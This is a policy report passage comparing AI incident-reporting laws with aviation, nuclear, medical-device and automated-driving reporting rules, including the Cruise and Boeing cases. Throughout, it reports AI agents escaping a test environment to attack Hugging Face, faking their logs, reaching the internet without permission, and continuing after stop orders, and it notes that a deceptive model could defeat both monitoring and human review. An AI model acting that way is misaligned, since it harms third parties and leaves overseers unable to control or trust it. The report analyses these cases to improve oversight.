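The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. In 2023 it received 106,087. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, about 85 per cent of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting systems. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

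### What a report protects

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" prevents the FAA from using a report as evidence against the person who sent it. "Transactional immunity" means the FAA waives the penalty for the violation itself, even if it learned of the violation from another source.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists the conditions for the waiver. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

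Suppose a pilot accidentally strays from her assigned altitude and reports it six days later. If the FAA finds out from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will waive any fine or licence suspension. If she waits twelve days to report, she may lose that waiver, although the FAA still can't use her report. If she left the altitude deliberately, she gets no waiver however quickly she reports. And if she hit another aircraft, NASA must pass her report to the NTSB and the FAA with her name on it.

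Some people probably file reports mainly to escape a fine, but that seems acceptable because the FAA might not otherwise get the information. A waiver can be too broad, though. The FAA narrowed the original one in 1979 after a period of controversy, and Reynard thinks that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thinks a system like this could start without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports as evidence.

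### Europe's two 72-hour periods

The EU requires many of the reports that Americans make voluntarily. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers "occurrences", which include events that endangered nobody but could endanger people if left uncorrected. Front-line staff must report occurrences that pose a significant risk, and voluntary systems collect the rest.

SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* explains that the deadlines come in sequence. A pilot, mechanic or ground handler has 72 hours from becoming aware of an occurrence to report it. The organisation then has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to tell the authorities. If a mechanic finds a dangerous fault at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells the airline at 9 a.m. on Thursday, the airline has until 9 a.m. on Sunday to report it.

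This arrangement avoids a problem in New York's AI law, which doesn't specify whose knowledge starts the 72 hours. In Europe the mechanic has her own deadline, and the airline can't blame her silence on an unclear procedure. But the authorities may wait six days for a report, which would be too long for many AI incidents.

The organisation must also investigate, and if its analysis identifies a safety risk, it has 30 days from the individual's report to send preliminary results and, in principle, three months to send final ones. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that authorities must demand better measures if the organisation's are ineffective. Authorities must also publish a yearly safety review that doesn't identify anyone.

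The regulation protects staff through "just culture". The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) quotes the legal definition, under which employers and authorities don't punish people for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This would protect a mechanic who misreads a poorly designed gauge, but not one who signs for an inspection he never did.

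The European Commission found that the regulation had led to more reports, and more complete ones, in its first five years, but that organisations had struggled particularly with just culture. That isn't surprising, since the rule requires managers to accept that an employee's expensive mistake was honest. Punishing a single reporter could also discourage many others from reporting.

### What the reports can't show

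NASA says its reporting system contributed to several major changes, including training crews to work better together and a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same fifty years, so nobody can tell how much of the gain in safety came from reporting.

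Voluntary reports also can't measure how common a problem is. Suppose pilots send in 200 reports about a confusing runway one year and 300 the next. If they reported a fifth of such events in the first year and two-fifths in the second, the number of events fell from 1,000 to 750.

The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine trends, although it considers them very effective for finding hazards. It adds that nobody verifies most of them. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

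NASA also surveyed pilots directly, which could have avoided the problem of who chooses to report. But an outside review found that the survey was also unfit for measuring rates or trends (Wood 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that a smaller voluntary programme received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF suggests that flying may have become safer, or that people may have reported less of what happened. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has published a paper that describes a large number of reports as often a sign of a healthy safety culture. DIGIT should be careful when it interprets the number of incidents in its first annual report.

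### Boeing and the 737 MAX

People can report only what they know about. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Before the first crash, most pilots could not have warned anyone about MCAS because they didn't know it existed. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the previous evening encountered the same fault and kept control, but they left much of what had happened out of the maintenance log.

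Boeing knew far more. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing's engineers had also discovered in 2017 that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The company decided that this wasn't a safety problem, and the FAA learned of it only after the first crash.

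That decision shows how little a 24-hour deadline achieves when the manufacturer determines whether anything reportable has happened. Officials overseeing AI depend on developers even more, since no outsider can examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Confidential reports from staff would help, and so would the power to inspect records without waiting for a report.

### What it would take to copy this for AI

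An AI version of the NTSB would need the right to see a developer's records, and it would have to have no power to fine the developer. METR came closest to this role after the attack on Hugging Face, but it has no legal powers, so it can see only what a developer agrees to show it. DIGIT isn't a good substitute because it can pass reports to other government bodies, so an engineer describing her own mistake would have to assume that the Attorney General might read her account.

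A third organisation with technical staff could run the confidential channel. The new centre at Binghamton University is one candidate, although pilots' experience with the FAA suggests that the centre's work for DIGIT might deter some people from reporting.

Such a channel might have helped at OpenAI, where a team noticed warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Almost the same amount of time passed between the near miss in Virginia and the TWA crash. If a team member had been able to tell an outside analyst about the signs in confidence, the analyst could have alerted every developer, including OpenAI's own leaders.

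Protection for AI staff would have to work differently, however. The FAA can encourage pilots to report by promising not to suspend their licences. AI engineers don't have licences, but their employer could dismiss them or sue them for revealing trade secrets, so the protection has to bind the company. Whistleblower rules provide some of this protection, but they are designed for people who accuse their employers, and most people who report near misses aren't accusing anyone.

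Hiding a reporter's identity is also harder in AI than in aviation, because perhaps six people know about a particular test of an unreleased model, whereas thousands of pilots use the same runway. The EU's definition of anonymisation covers the organisation's name as well as the individual's (European Union, 2014), but with so few frontier developers a reader could often guess both. Analysts could reduce the risk by publishing only the hazard and what to check or, if the hazard isn't urgent, by waiting until they can combine several reports.

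Investigators also need technical records they can trust. For an AI incident, these would include the exact version of the model, its instructions and permissions, and everything it did. Developers should store the records where the model can't alter them, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their logs. The aviation rule on preserving recordings would be easy to adapt. A developer would keep everything relevant to a reported incident until the investigator released it.

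Common formats would let investigators combine records from different companies, such as Hugging Face's records of the attack and OpenAI's logs of the agents responsible.

### Why the comparison only goes so far

Airlines fly similar aircraft to the same airports, so a hazard that one crew meets will probably affect others. A handful of AI developers would produce far fewer reports than aviation does, so analysts would find it harder to spot patterns, but they could phone every developer in an afternoon. They could also get more reports by accepting them from outside testers, cloud providers and business customers, much as NASA accepts them from anyone.

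Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle. An airline gains little by hiding a badly painted runway, but an AI company that reports a near miss may reveal that it has an unreleased model and what the model can do. Even European governments were reluctant to share aviation data under the pre-2014 rules because they feared others would use it to compare their safety records. AI developers would probably share less than airlines do unless the law required it, so a confidential channel for staff should supplement mandatory reports rather than replace them.

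AI also has no agreed equivalent of airworthiness standards. Regulators approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so investigators can later check whether a failed part met it. No regulator approves a frontier model's design, so if a model deceives its testers in one task out of 10,000, experts may disagree about whether that is a defect, a known limitation or an acceptable result.

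The same gap makes just culture hard to apply. An airline can compare a pilot's decision with her training and the checklist for that situation. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have made an honest mistake when they let a hacking test continue after the June alert, but there is no accepted professional standard for when to stop such a test. Developers could write one together before the next incident, and staff would then know which decisions they could safely admit to.

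## What nuclear power, medicine and automated driving show about follow-up

Every American nuclear reactor has technical specifications that set out when staff must shut it down. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such standard when they had to decide whether to stop a test. When reactor staff start a required shutdown, they have four hours to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, and 60 days to send it a written explanation. New York's AI law sets a deadline for the first report but none for an explanation.

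### One, four or eight hours

How soon a nuclear plant must first report an event depends on how urgently officials need to know. The examples below come from the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

| Deadline | What the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | It has declared an emergency, or staff have departed from the technical specifications under the rule that allows this |
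| 4 hours | A shutdown that the specifications require has begun, the reactor's protection system has unexpectedly activated, or the company plans a news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | Staff find that the main safety barriers are seriously degraded, that a fault could have disabled a vital safety function, or that the plant has lost much of its ability to communicate in an emergency |

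Staff report through a dedicated notification system. In all but the mildest class of emergency, they must also switch on a data link to the NRC within an hour. According to an NRC training manual, immediate reports are required because the agency may have to act at once to protect the public or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. The agency's newer Part 53 rules use the same three reporting deadlines, according to the eCFR.

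The one-hour period for an emergency starts when the plant declares it, but the other reporting periods generally start when the event occurs. Starting then is stricter than New York's reasonable-belief test, and it is realistic only because people watch a reactor's instruments day and night. OpenAI could not have met such a deadline for the Medicare breach, since its first known record of the breach dates from 54 days later. But an AI law could set a deadline of a few hours for events that a developer sees as they happen, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

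A nuclear plant must notify the NRC within four hours if it plans a news release about a public safety matter, or has told or will tell another government agency about it. This requirement would be easy to copy. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to contact DIGIT around the time of its public notice on 21 July 2026, and again when it emailed Services Australia in September. Nobody would first have had to decide whether the events met the definition of a critical safety incident.

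While the event is still going on, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the plant must keep a line open to the agency until the event ends. The duty to report puzzling behaviour would suit AI particularly well, because a developer may see what a model did without knowing why.

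### The 60-day report

The written report is due 60 days after the plant discovers the event. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a narrative that an expert unfamiliar with the plant could follow. The report must also give the causes of each failure, if known, and describe how staff discovered it. It must assess the safety consequences, including whether backup equipment was available. The operator must also describe its planned corrective actions, mention earlier similar events at the plant, and name a contact for questions.

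Most of this would apply to AI with little change. A 60-day deadline counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face, would have fallen on 18 September. By then METR's findings about the faked logs had been public for more than three weeks, so OpenAI could have included them in the report. The section on earlier similar events would have been the most uncomfortable to write, because in May a team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

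Nuclear plant operators must report near misses that reveal a serious weakness. If inspectors find that both of a plant's emergency generators would have failed to start, the operator must report it even if nobody had needed the generators, because the plant could have lost a vital safety function. The operator generally doesn't have to report a single faulty generator if the other could have done the same job. An AI law could likewise require a report when a developer discovers that nothing was monitoring a powerful agent for a week, but not when one monitor failed and another covered the same activity.

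The nuclear rule also has a better exclusion for tests. The plant doesn't have to report the activation of a safety system if the activation "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence" of testing or operation. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a test but wasn't part of OpenAI's plan, so similar wording in the AI laws would have made it clear that the exclusion didn't apply.

The nuclear rules have changed with experience. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced or ended reporting of events with little or no safety significance. That is some reason to start with a fairly wide definition of a reportable AI incident and narrow it later, because a regulator learns which kinds of report are useless mainly by receiving them.

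### Could AI incidents have a severity scale?

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 so that officials could explain to the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and severity increases roughly tenfold with each level. Three Mile Island is rated level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7.

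A rating on the scale depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safeguards. An event that released no radiation can still reach level 3 if almost nothing was left to prevent an accident.

Each AI incident could get one score for harm and another for lost safeguards, meaning how close it came to something worse. This would help because many of the incidents of 2026 did little damage but exposed serious weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face would score low on harm and high on lost safeguards, since the agents left their closed environment and the victim noticed before OpenAI did. The mistaken visa applications would score low on both. A theft of model weights that had hurt nobody would score zero on harm but very high on lost safeguards, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy.

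The second score would be hard to calculate. Nuclear engineers know which safeguards a plant has and can test many of them separately. An AI developer might list a closed test environment, automated monitoring and human review as three safeguards, but a model that is good at deception could defeat both the monitoring and the review. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and nuclear plants must report certain cases in which a single cause disables several safety systems. An AI scale would have to count safeguards as one if they can fail together.

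Countries rate the severity of their own nuclear events, and first ratings can be badly wrong. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. They had limited information, but a government also has reasons to hope that its own accident is minor.

An AI developer would have even stronger reasons to choose a low level. Its first report could propose a provisional level, worded as "at least level 2" so that raising it later would be less embarrassing. A body with no stake in the company, such as the new centre at Binghamton University, could then set the final level after reading the full report.

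The level shouldn't decide whether the developer has to report at all, because the developer would have to judge the level before knowing the facts. New York's deception clause already requires developers to make a judgment that early.

### Reporting periods in medicine

Medical regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also set shorter deadlines for more urgent events, although most of their deadlines are much longer than those for nuclear power.

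| | Urgent or serious events | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, US | 5 working days, if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or if the FDA asks | 30 days |
| Devices, EU | 2 days for a serious public health threat; 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in somebody's health | 15 days for other serious incidents |
| Medicines, US | 15 days for a serious and unexpected reaction | In periodic reports |
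| Medicines, EU | 15 days for a serious reaction | 90 days |

The five-day rule is in the eCFR's *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, and the two-day and ten-day rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017).

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 15-day reporting period for medical devices to 30 days, except for deaths, serious declines in health and public health threats, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. Makers of higher-risk devices would also update their periodic safety reports less often, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

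The proposal isn't law yet. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform on 3 December 2026, and the full Parliament is expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Negotiations with the member states' governments would follow. Keeping the short deadlines for the worst cases seems sensible. California could similarly treat urgent cases differently, by shortening the deadline for urgent AI reports to 48 hours and leaving the deadline for other reports unchanged.

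Under the American medical device rule, a manufacturer has 30 days to report after it becomes aware of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests a reportable event. According to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the report must include everything "reasonably known" to the company. That includes anything it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device, so a manufacturer can't leave out information by choosing not to investigate.

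The manufacturer must also investigate the cause of each event. If its report is incomplete, it must explain why, describe what it did to get the missing information, and file a supplement if it gets that information later. It must report even malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. For example, it could have to report that an infusion pump delivered ten times the intended dose during a bench test.

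Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals must also report a suspected device-related death to both the agency and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The FDA can therefore notice if a manufacturer doesn't report a death. The state AI laws put no such duty on customers. If an AI agent kills a patient in a New York hospital, those laws don't require the hospital to tell the developer or DIGIT, even though the hospital will probably know first.

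### Late and missing device reports

A legal deadline doesn't ensure that reports arrive on time. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared when each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with when the FDA received the report.

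BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a sample of 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, covering 13,587 deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
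| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports are known to have missed the deadline, or 16 per cent of those with valid dates. They include 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that figure includes the reports without usable dates.

Two-thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Needing another week to finish an investigation can't explain delays that long, and doubling the deadline to 60 days would have made little difference. Reports were also late more often for high-risk devices, where lateness could do more harm. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 per cent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for low-risk ones.

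Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8 per cent of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Medical Device Network lists Becton Dickinson, Medtronic, Abbott and Boston Scientific among the companies with the most late reports, and says that 13 devices, including infusion pumps, glucose monitors and insulin pumps, accounted for half of the total.

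Manufacturers supplied the dates used in the study, so some may be wrong. The researchers couldn't tell why reports were late or whether the delays hurt patients, and they didn't examine whether the FDA would have acted differently with earlier reports. They still recommended more active enforcement, as MedTech Dive reports.

DIGIT could repeat this study only if its form included a field for when the developer learned of the incident. The form should also reject blank or impossible dates, which made 685,094 device reports unusable.

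The study also can't count events that nobody reported. Manufacturers submit more than 95 per cent of the reports in the FDA's database, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). If a manufacturer never reports an event, the database may have no record of it.

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Doctors or patients could choose whether to report most of these reactions, so the figure doesn't measure how often companies break mandatory reporting rules.

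An editorial published with the BMJ study favours active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in the records of ordinary medical care. The equivalent for AI would be an outside check of developers' logs. If an auditor examined 1,000 randomly chosen agent runs from a company that had reported no events and found three that were reportable, DIGIT would learn more than from a year of waiting for filings.

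This kind of research is possible because the FDA's database, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, is open to anyone. The agency updates it monthly and replaces trade secrets and personal details with codes that show the legal reason for each omission. New York's AI incident reports will be confidential, so outside researchers couldn't check whether they were late even if they contained the right dates.

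### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies had to report the more serious crashes within one day of receiving notice, and update the report ten days after that notice. For automated driving systems, these included any crash that injured a pedestrian. Companies reported less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

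NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. For serious crashes, companies had to file one report within five days instead of a one-day report and a ten-day update, though they still had to correct it if important new facts emerged. This reduced paperwork, and a report on the fifth day is probably more accurate than one on the first. But officials may learn of a crash four days later, while other cars with the same software are still on the road. The nuclear rules handle this tradeoff better, because plant operators telephone within hours and write the full account later.

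### The Cruise case

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise filed its first report with NHTSA the next day, within the deadline. The report described the collision but left out the dragging, although employees had already seen video of it. The ten-day update also left out the dragging.

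Cruise had also arranged to show the video to several regulators without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for the company, concluded that internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video and that Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging to them. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. In its later agreement with prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

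The consequences came in stages:

- On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.
- In June 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission for withholding information.
- In September 2024, it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, with extra reporting duties for at least two years.
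- In November 2024, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business in which GM had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, partly because of the false report and partly because of cost and competition.

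A later deadline wouldn't have prevented any of this, because Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed. Its report was on time and included useful information about the collision, but an official reading it would have thought the car had stopped safely after the impact, and would have been less likely to ask whether every other Cruise car might also drag someone. The dragging revealed more about the software than any other part of the crash, since a human driver had caused the first collision.

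AI incident reports could contain the same error because New York requires only a "short and plain statement". In the imaginary hospital case, a developer could truthfully write that its agent changed a patient's dose, without mentioning that the agent continued for twenty minutes after staff ordered it to stop. A good report would cover the period from the first sign of trouble until engineers had contained the model, and would include anything that made the harm worse.

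Before the developer files a report, someone who has seen the logs but didn't write the report should read it and name the most serious known fact it leaves out, if there is one. The developer should then add that fact. It can attach logs or video as evidence but should also describe the important parts in words, so that officials don't have to find them. If the developer doesn't yet have a fact, it can say so in the report.

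### The industries side by side

The table below compares these rules with those in cybersecurity and aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, lists seven features of reporting systems that can be used to test the choice of columns: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether harm must have occurred, how the authorities enforce the duty, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

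The framework supports including columns on near misses, investigation and publication. It doesn't treat timing as a separate feature, but the Cruise and device cases suggest that the starting point and the follow-up matter at least as much as the first deadline. The table omits anonymity because every rule in it requires reports from organisations, which officials must be able to identify. It also omits enforcement, which is too complicated to compare in one column.

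New York's AI law is the only rule in the table that leaves follow-up entirely to the developer. Most of the others also rely on the company to investigate itself, but require it to send further information.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First deadline | Follow-up | Do near misses count? | Who investigates | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: New York | Reasonable belief or determination | 72 hours | Optional | Rarely, under the deception clause | The law names nobody | DIGIT's annual report |
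| Cybersecurity: CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | When new facts emerge | Generally not | The company; CISA can demand information | Not the individual reports |
| Cybersecurity: NIS2 (EU) | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report a month later | Some, if they could cause severe disruption | The company, under national supervision | Usually not the reports |
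| Aviation accidents (US) | The accident or listed incident | Immediately | 10 days after an accident | Some listed incidents | NTSB | Findings and recommendations |
| Aviation occurrences (EU) | Awareness | 72 hours for staff, then 72 for the organisation | 30 days, then three months | Yes | The organisation, under official oversight | Anonymous yearly review |
| Nuclear power (US) | Declaration of an emergency, or the event | 1, 4 or 8 hours | 60 days after discovery | Yes, if a vital safety function could have failed | The operator, under NRC oversight | Most notices and written reports |
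| Medical devices (US) | Information that reasonably suggests an event | 30 days, or 5 working days | When missing facts emerge | Yes, for dangerous malfunctions | The manufacturer | Database with some details removed |
| Medical devices (EU) | Awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | Full report after an incomplete one | Yes, if serious harm might have followed | The manufacturer, under official oversight | Safety notices to users |
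| Medicines (US) | Receiving information about a reaction | 15 days if serious and unexpected | 15 days after new information | Generally not | The company | Database without patients' names |
| Automated driving (US, 2025 order) | Notice of a crash | 5 days if serious | When important new facts emerge | No | The company; NHTSA can open its own investigation | Crash data with some details removed |

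## What authorities do with the reports and how breaches are punished

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer, but the law sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require DIGIT to act on the report or anyone to investigate the incident. It also doesn't expressly allow DIGIT to demand a developer's logs or inspect the developer's offices.

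In the imaginary hospital case, an agent keeps changing drug doses and a patient ends up in intensive care. The developer files its report on 4 March 2027. DIGIT may then pass the report to other government bodies, such as the state health department, after considering how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. It must at least consider sending the report to the Attorney General. Nothing else has to happen until DIGIT's first yearly report, due from 1 January 2028, almost ten months after the filing.

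DIGIT may be able to fill part of this gap itself. The Act's rulemaking section, in the New York State Senate's S. 8828, lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". That seems to give it enough authority to require a final report on each incident, although a developer could argue that the office may only consider such a requirement, not impose it.

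### Confidential reports and anonymous totals

Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, so journalists and researchers can't use it to get them. The exemption still applies after DIGIT sends a report to another agency, but it covers only public-records requests. If the injured patient sued the developer, a judge could probably order the company to hand over its own copy of the report.

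The yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders must contain anonymised totals for the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, any recommended changes to the law, and other relevant developments. The Act doesn't expressly require DIGIT to publish the report, but the exemption for incident reports doesn't cover it, so anyone should be able to request a copy, although putting it online would save time.

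California's system is much the same. *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and lets members of the public report incidents too. Cal OES starts its yearly anonymised reports in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's start a year later.

The first California report may be very short, because Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold and the law didn't cover the other well-known breaches of 2026. Someone who read only the official totals could easily conclude that there were few incidents that year. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and an almost empty report would be a good reason to update it.

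Anonymity does little to hide a developer's identity when there are so few developers. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, and DIGIT must publish a list of registered large developers. Suppose that list has eight names and the yearly report mentions one loss of control that injured a hospital patient. Each of the other seven companies would know it wasn't responsible and could narrow the candidates to seven. The hospital's staff would already know which developer was involved, and the local newspaper probably would too.

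Statisticians often deal with this problem by suppressing any count below five or ten. DIGIT would then have to suppress nearly everything.

Anonymity barely benefits a company when the incident is already public. It benefits the company more when nobody outside has heard of the incident, but then customers can't tell whether they are using the model involved. Nuclear regulators publish most event reports with the plant's name, and operators keep filing because they have to. A company with a legal duty to report needs less encouragement than a pilot who voluntarily reports her own mistake. New York's legislators could reasonably let DIGIT name the developer after a year while still protecting individual employees.

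Until they do, DIGIT could describe the hazard without naming the company. A warning that "the stop command reached only one of several running copies of the agent" would help other developers even if they didn't know who made the mistake.

### DIGIT's money and staff

Funding shouldn't be DIGIT's main problem, because large developers pay its costs in proportional shares. If it employed 20 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, the total would be $5 million a year, or $625,000 per company if eight companies split it equally. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $625,000 in about eight minutes. The Act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on a company's size.

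A regulator funded by the companies it regulates is under much less pressure to favour them than an auditor paid by its client, because the companies can't choose another regulator or withhold payment.

Finding staff will be harder, because states and developers want the same few people and developers can pay them far more. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi et al., Michael Chen has since moved to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, to OpenAI.

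The research centre at Binghamton could lend DIGIT some expertise. But DIGIT may share incident reports only with "governmental entities", and a centre at a state university with private donors may not fully qualify. A written agreement before the first emergency would be sensible. The AI unit that the Attorney General announced in November 2026 should also help, mainly with cases that go to court.

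DIGIT can also learn about incidents from the public. A nurse in the hospital case could file a report, which would partly make up for her hospital having no duty to report. However, the form will include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and she is unlikely to know the answer. DIGIT may review reports from the public but doesn't have to.

Ignoring them would be a mistake. If DIGIT forwards the nurse's account to the developer, the developer then knows facts that could start its 72-hour deadline. If DIGIT has her account but never receives one from the company, it has reason to suspect a missed report. Thousands of people may also use the form for minor complaints, such as a chatbot being rude, so DIGIT will need a quick way to pick out reports from hospitals, companies and police forces.

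### Fines that large companies would barely notice

DIGIT can't fine a developer for failing to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can seek that penalty, by suing in court. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The fines apply when a large developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires;
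- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
- fails to report an incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

A late report probably counts as a failure to report "as required". California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage.

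In the EU, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows how long a company takes to earn revenue equal to each maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million a year | Revenue of $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1 million | 17.5 hours | 13 minutes |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 53 hours | 39 minutes |
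| EU: 3 per cent of turnover | 11 days | 11 days |

For the larger company, 3 per cent is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times New York's fine for a first violation. The European Commission may never impose that maximum, but it can impose a fine large enough for the company's shareholders to notice.

A fine also deters a company only if it expects to be caught. Suppose a developer with a reportable incident puts the chance of discovery at one in five. The expected fine for staying silent is then $200,000. If the report could delay by a week a product that brings in $10 million a day, silence would save $70 million. Compliance therefore has to depend mostly on the company's reputation, its employees' consciences and the threat of other lawsuits.

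New York's penalties also do not always match the seriousness of the breach. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but one that conceals a fatal incident can keep operating and faces a first fine of at most $1 million. Legislators could fix this by allowing courts to suspend a model's use in New York when its developer deliberately fails to report an incident.

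The Act lists no fine for smaller developers, even though they have the same duty to report. It preserves remedies under other laws, and New York's Attorney General can already go to court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, so a small company that routinely ignored the duty might still face a case. A single missed report would be harder to pursue. Exempting smaller developers from the fines seems misguided, because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A fine set as a share of spending on computing would have suited companies of any size.

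Victims can't sue a developer under the Act, because it creates no private right of action. The injured patient could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, and the developer could argue that the hospital was to blame.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco under general law that is much older than any AI statute. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first case a state has brought specifically over the alleged AI cyberattacks.

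The central allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It alleges that:

- OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies;
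- in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources;
- the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety;
- OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing;
- it has obstructed the state's investigation.

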